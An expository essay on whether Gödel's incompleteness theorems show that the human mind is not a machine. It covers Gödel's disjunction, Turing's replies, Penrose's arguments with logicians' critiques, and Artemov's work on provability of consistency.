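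Penrose accepts that people might follow an algorithm they can't know to be sound (to yield only truths), but he finds this very implausible (Penrose 1996). He argues that such an algorithm would have to correctly answer questions that the usual axioms of set theory cannot settle, and that our remote ancestors gained nothing from answering them. He thinks natural selection is more likely to have favoured a general capacity for understanding, which he takes to be non-computational. This is an argument about evolution, and Gödel's theorem doesn't support it. A general capacity to reason could have been useful to our ancestors whether or not it is computational.

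Penrose also considers robots that learn mathematics. He argues that even if the finished robot is too complicated for anyone to understand, its builders know the procedures that produced it and could in principle use them to construct the corresponding formal system. Perhaps they could, but they would then know only which system it is, not whether it is consistent. Even when a program is short and clear, its builders may have no way to find out whether it will ever print a contradiction.

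### Gödel's disjunction

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded more cautiously that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or there are problems in arithmetic that people can never solve by any proof they could conceive. He allowed that both might be true. He had in mind an idealised mathematician who has unlimited time and establishes only truths.

To see why at least one must be true, suppose that the first is false, so that a machine prints exactly the statements people can establish. All of these are true, so the corresponding system F is consistent. By the second theorem, F does not prove the sentence that expresses its consistency. People can establish only what F proves, so they can't establish this sentence, although it is true. They can't establish its negation either, because the negation is false. Whether F is consistent is then a problem that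 no human being can ever solve.

Gödel called the disjunction a "mathematically established fact". He did not choose between the alternatives because his theorems do not rule out a machine that matches the mathematical mind. They imply only that people could never prove such a machine correct. In that case, he said, the mind would be a machine "unable to completely understand its own functioning".

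Gödel believed the first alternative, that the human mind surpasses any finite machine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought human reason would be fatally irrational if it asked questions it could not answer. He didn't claim this was a proof, but he hoped that solving the paradoxes that arise when a concept such as truth applies to itself would lead to one.

The logician William Reinhardt later made the disjunction exact. He used a theory with axioms for arithmetic, for truth, and for what an idealised mind can prove, and derived the disjunction from them. The axioms are generous to the mind, which knows every truth of first-order logic, however long. Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson also found out which versions of mechanism these axioms allow:

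| Claim | Consistent with the axioms? |
|---|---|
| Some machine prints exactly what people can establish. | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| People can establish that some machine does this. | Yes (Carlson) |
| There is a particular machine of which people can establish this. | No (Reinhardt) |

Mechanists need only the first claim. Koellner suggests that Lucas and Penrose may have found a good argument against the third and mistaken it for an argument against the first. The consistency results also show that the same axioms cannot refute the first claim. An opponent of mechanism needs a further assumption about the mind, which Gödel's theorem does not provide.

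### Turing on intuition and ingenuity

Turing discussed what Gödel's theorem means for mathematicians more than twenty years before Lucas. In his doctoral thesis, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, published in 1939, he described mathematical reasoning as a combination of intuition and ingenuity. Intuition is making spontaneous judgments without conscious reasoning. Ingenuity is arranging propositions, perhaps with the help of drawings, so that the intuitive judgments still required are easy to make and hard to doubt.

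Within a fixed formal system, a machine can do without ingenuity by going through all the proofs until it finds the right one. Intuition is harder to replace. In his doctoral thesis, Turing studied series of systems in which each new system adds a statement that the earlier ones cannot prove, such as the statement that they are consistent. *Alan Turing and the Turing Test* (Hodges, 2008) quotes his description of the added statements as "seen intuitively to be correct". Hodges thinks that at this time Turing left open whether intuition goes beyond what a machine can compute. This reading fits the thesis's use of an "oracle", a hypothetical source of answers that no machine could compute.

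Hodges believes Turing changed his mind in about 1941, when he was breaking codes at Bletchley Park and began to discuss chess-playing machines with colleagues. The date is a guess, since Turing wrote little about how his ideas developed. By 1947 he had an answer to people who used Gödel's theorem to argue that machines could not be intelligent.

### Machines that make mistakes

In his 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, Turing pointed out that the theorems apply only to machines that never make mistakes. People do make mistakes, and he asked for "fair play" for machines. A machine that is also allowed to make mistakes may do as well as a mathematician.

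The printing problem shows how much difference it makes to let a machine correct its answers. No machine can always answer correctly whether a given machine ever prints a 0. But a machine can start by answering "never", run the given machine, and change its answer if a 0 appears. It always gives an answer and eventually corrects every wrong one. The only drawback is that nobody can tell in general whether a "never" is final. A mathematician who publishes a result and withdraws it years later is in much the same position.

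In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Turing returned to what he called the mathematical objection. He replied that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of the limitations that apply to machines. He added that a person who finds a machine's error scores a "petty triumph" over that one machine, and that nobody could triumph over all machines at once.

Lucas answered that the issue is whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior. If for every machine there is something a mind can do and the machine can't, no machine is equivalent to a mind, even if another machine could do that thing. Lucas is right about this, and Turing's remark about petty triumphs is a weak reply. But Turing's other point still stands, because Lucas has to show that people can reliably recognise the Gödel sentence of every such machine as true.

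Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas gave a good answer, which was that human inconsistencies are like a machine's occasional malfunctions, not part of its normal operation. An inconsistent system proves every statement, but people do not assert just anything, and they give up one side of a contradiction when they notice it.

Penrose likewise argues that mathematicians can in principle correct their errors, and says his concern is an ideal of mathematical understanding that individuals only approximate. He warns that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, the whole of science would collapse. But then his argument is about the ideal rather than actual people, who might be machines that come close to it. Penrose asks how people could even aim at a non-computational ideal if they were machines. A possible answer is that they could do so as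 the machine that corrects its answers about printing does, by getting closer and closer to a complete list of right answers that no machine could produce without error.

Some recent work on the limits of AI avoids this dispute. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) uses Gödel's and Turing's results but does not aim to show that people can do what AI systems cannot. A core objection it gives to Lucas and Penrose is that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound, a point that goes back to Turing.

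### Penrose's second argument

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose presented a new argument that doesn't require anyone to know which machine they are. A mathematician considers some system F and reasons as follows, where "I am F" is short for "F covers every method of proof available to people":

1. Suppose I am F. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound.
2. Let F′ be F with "I am F" as an extra axiom. On the same supposition, F′ is sound too.
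3. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, and F′ does not prove it.
4. But I have just derived that sentence from the supposition that I am F, and F′ is supposed to cover everything I can derive in this way.
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

Here the mathematician has to trust her own methods, but she doesn't have to examine F and find it consistent. Since F could be any system, she could conclude that she is not a machine at all.

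Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, considered this argument much more interesting than the first. He objected to its first step because he thinks that assuming we know we are sound already leads to a contradiction. If so, we can learn nothing about machines from the contradiction in step 5, since it would arise even for a mind that is not a machine. Penrose replied that trusting oneself is harmless if the trust covers only statements that a certain Turing machine never halts. But the mathematician also has to reason about "I am F", which is not a statement of that type.

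Logicians who have tried to formalize Penrose's argument have found that it breaks down at this point. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, explains that the argument requires a notion of truth that applies to statements which themselves mention truth. Without restrictions, such a notion leads to the liar paradox, in which "this statement is not true" is true if it isn't and not true if it is. Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, concludes that Penrose's premises are inconsistent if he relies on an unrestricted notion, and that the usual restrictions either invalidate his reasoning or require further assumptions. Stern, in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, proves that no consistent theory allows a straightforward version of the argument. He constructs a theory in which Penrose's general strategy works, but finds the resulting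 argument implausible.

### A system that checks its own proofs

Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, disputes the idea that a machine cannot prove its own consistency. He accepts Gödel's second theorem, but he thinks the sentence it shows to be unprovable expresses more than consistency. Only ordinary whole numbers can code actual proofs. Peano arithmetic cannot single out the ordinary numbers, because its axioms also hold in structures that contain infinitely large "numbers". In some of these structures, an infinitely large number satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of 0 = 1", although it doesn't correspond to any actual proof.

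Artemov therefore replaces the single sentence with an endless list: 0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1, 1 does not, 2 does not, and so on. He gives a rule that turns any number n into a proof of the statement about n, and shows that Peano arithmetic can prove that the rule always works. If n codes a proof, the rule finds a limit on the complexity of that proof's formulas. Peano arithmetic can define truth for formulas up to any given limit, though not for all formulas at once. Using the definition for that limit, it can show that every line of the proof is true, so none can be 0 = 1.

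Artemov concludes that his result dismantles Lucas and Penrose's argument. It weakens their claim that a machine cannot verify its own consistency, if one accepts the list as a statement of consistency. But Lucas's argument requires only a truth that the machine never prints, and Gödel's original sentence is still one for Peano arithmetic. Peano arithmetic cannot get from the separate statements on the list to the general statement that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1. Artemov also reports that his method cannot be used in Peano arithmetic to verify the consistency of any system that adds this general statement to Peano arithmetic's axioms. Someone who accepts the statement therefore still goes beyond Peano arithmetic, as would a machine with the statement among its axioms.
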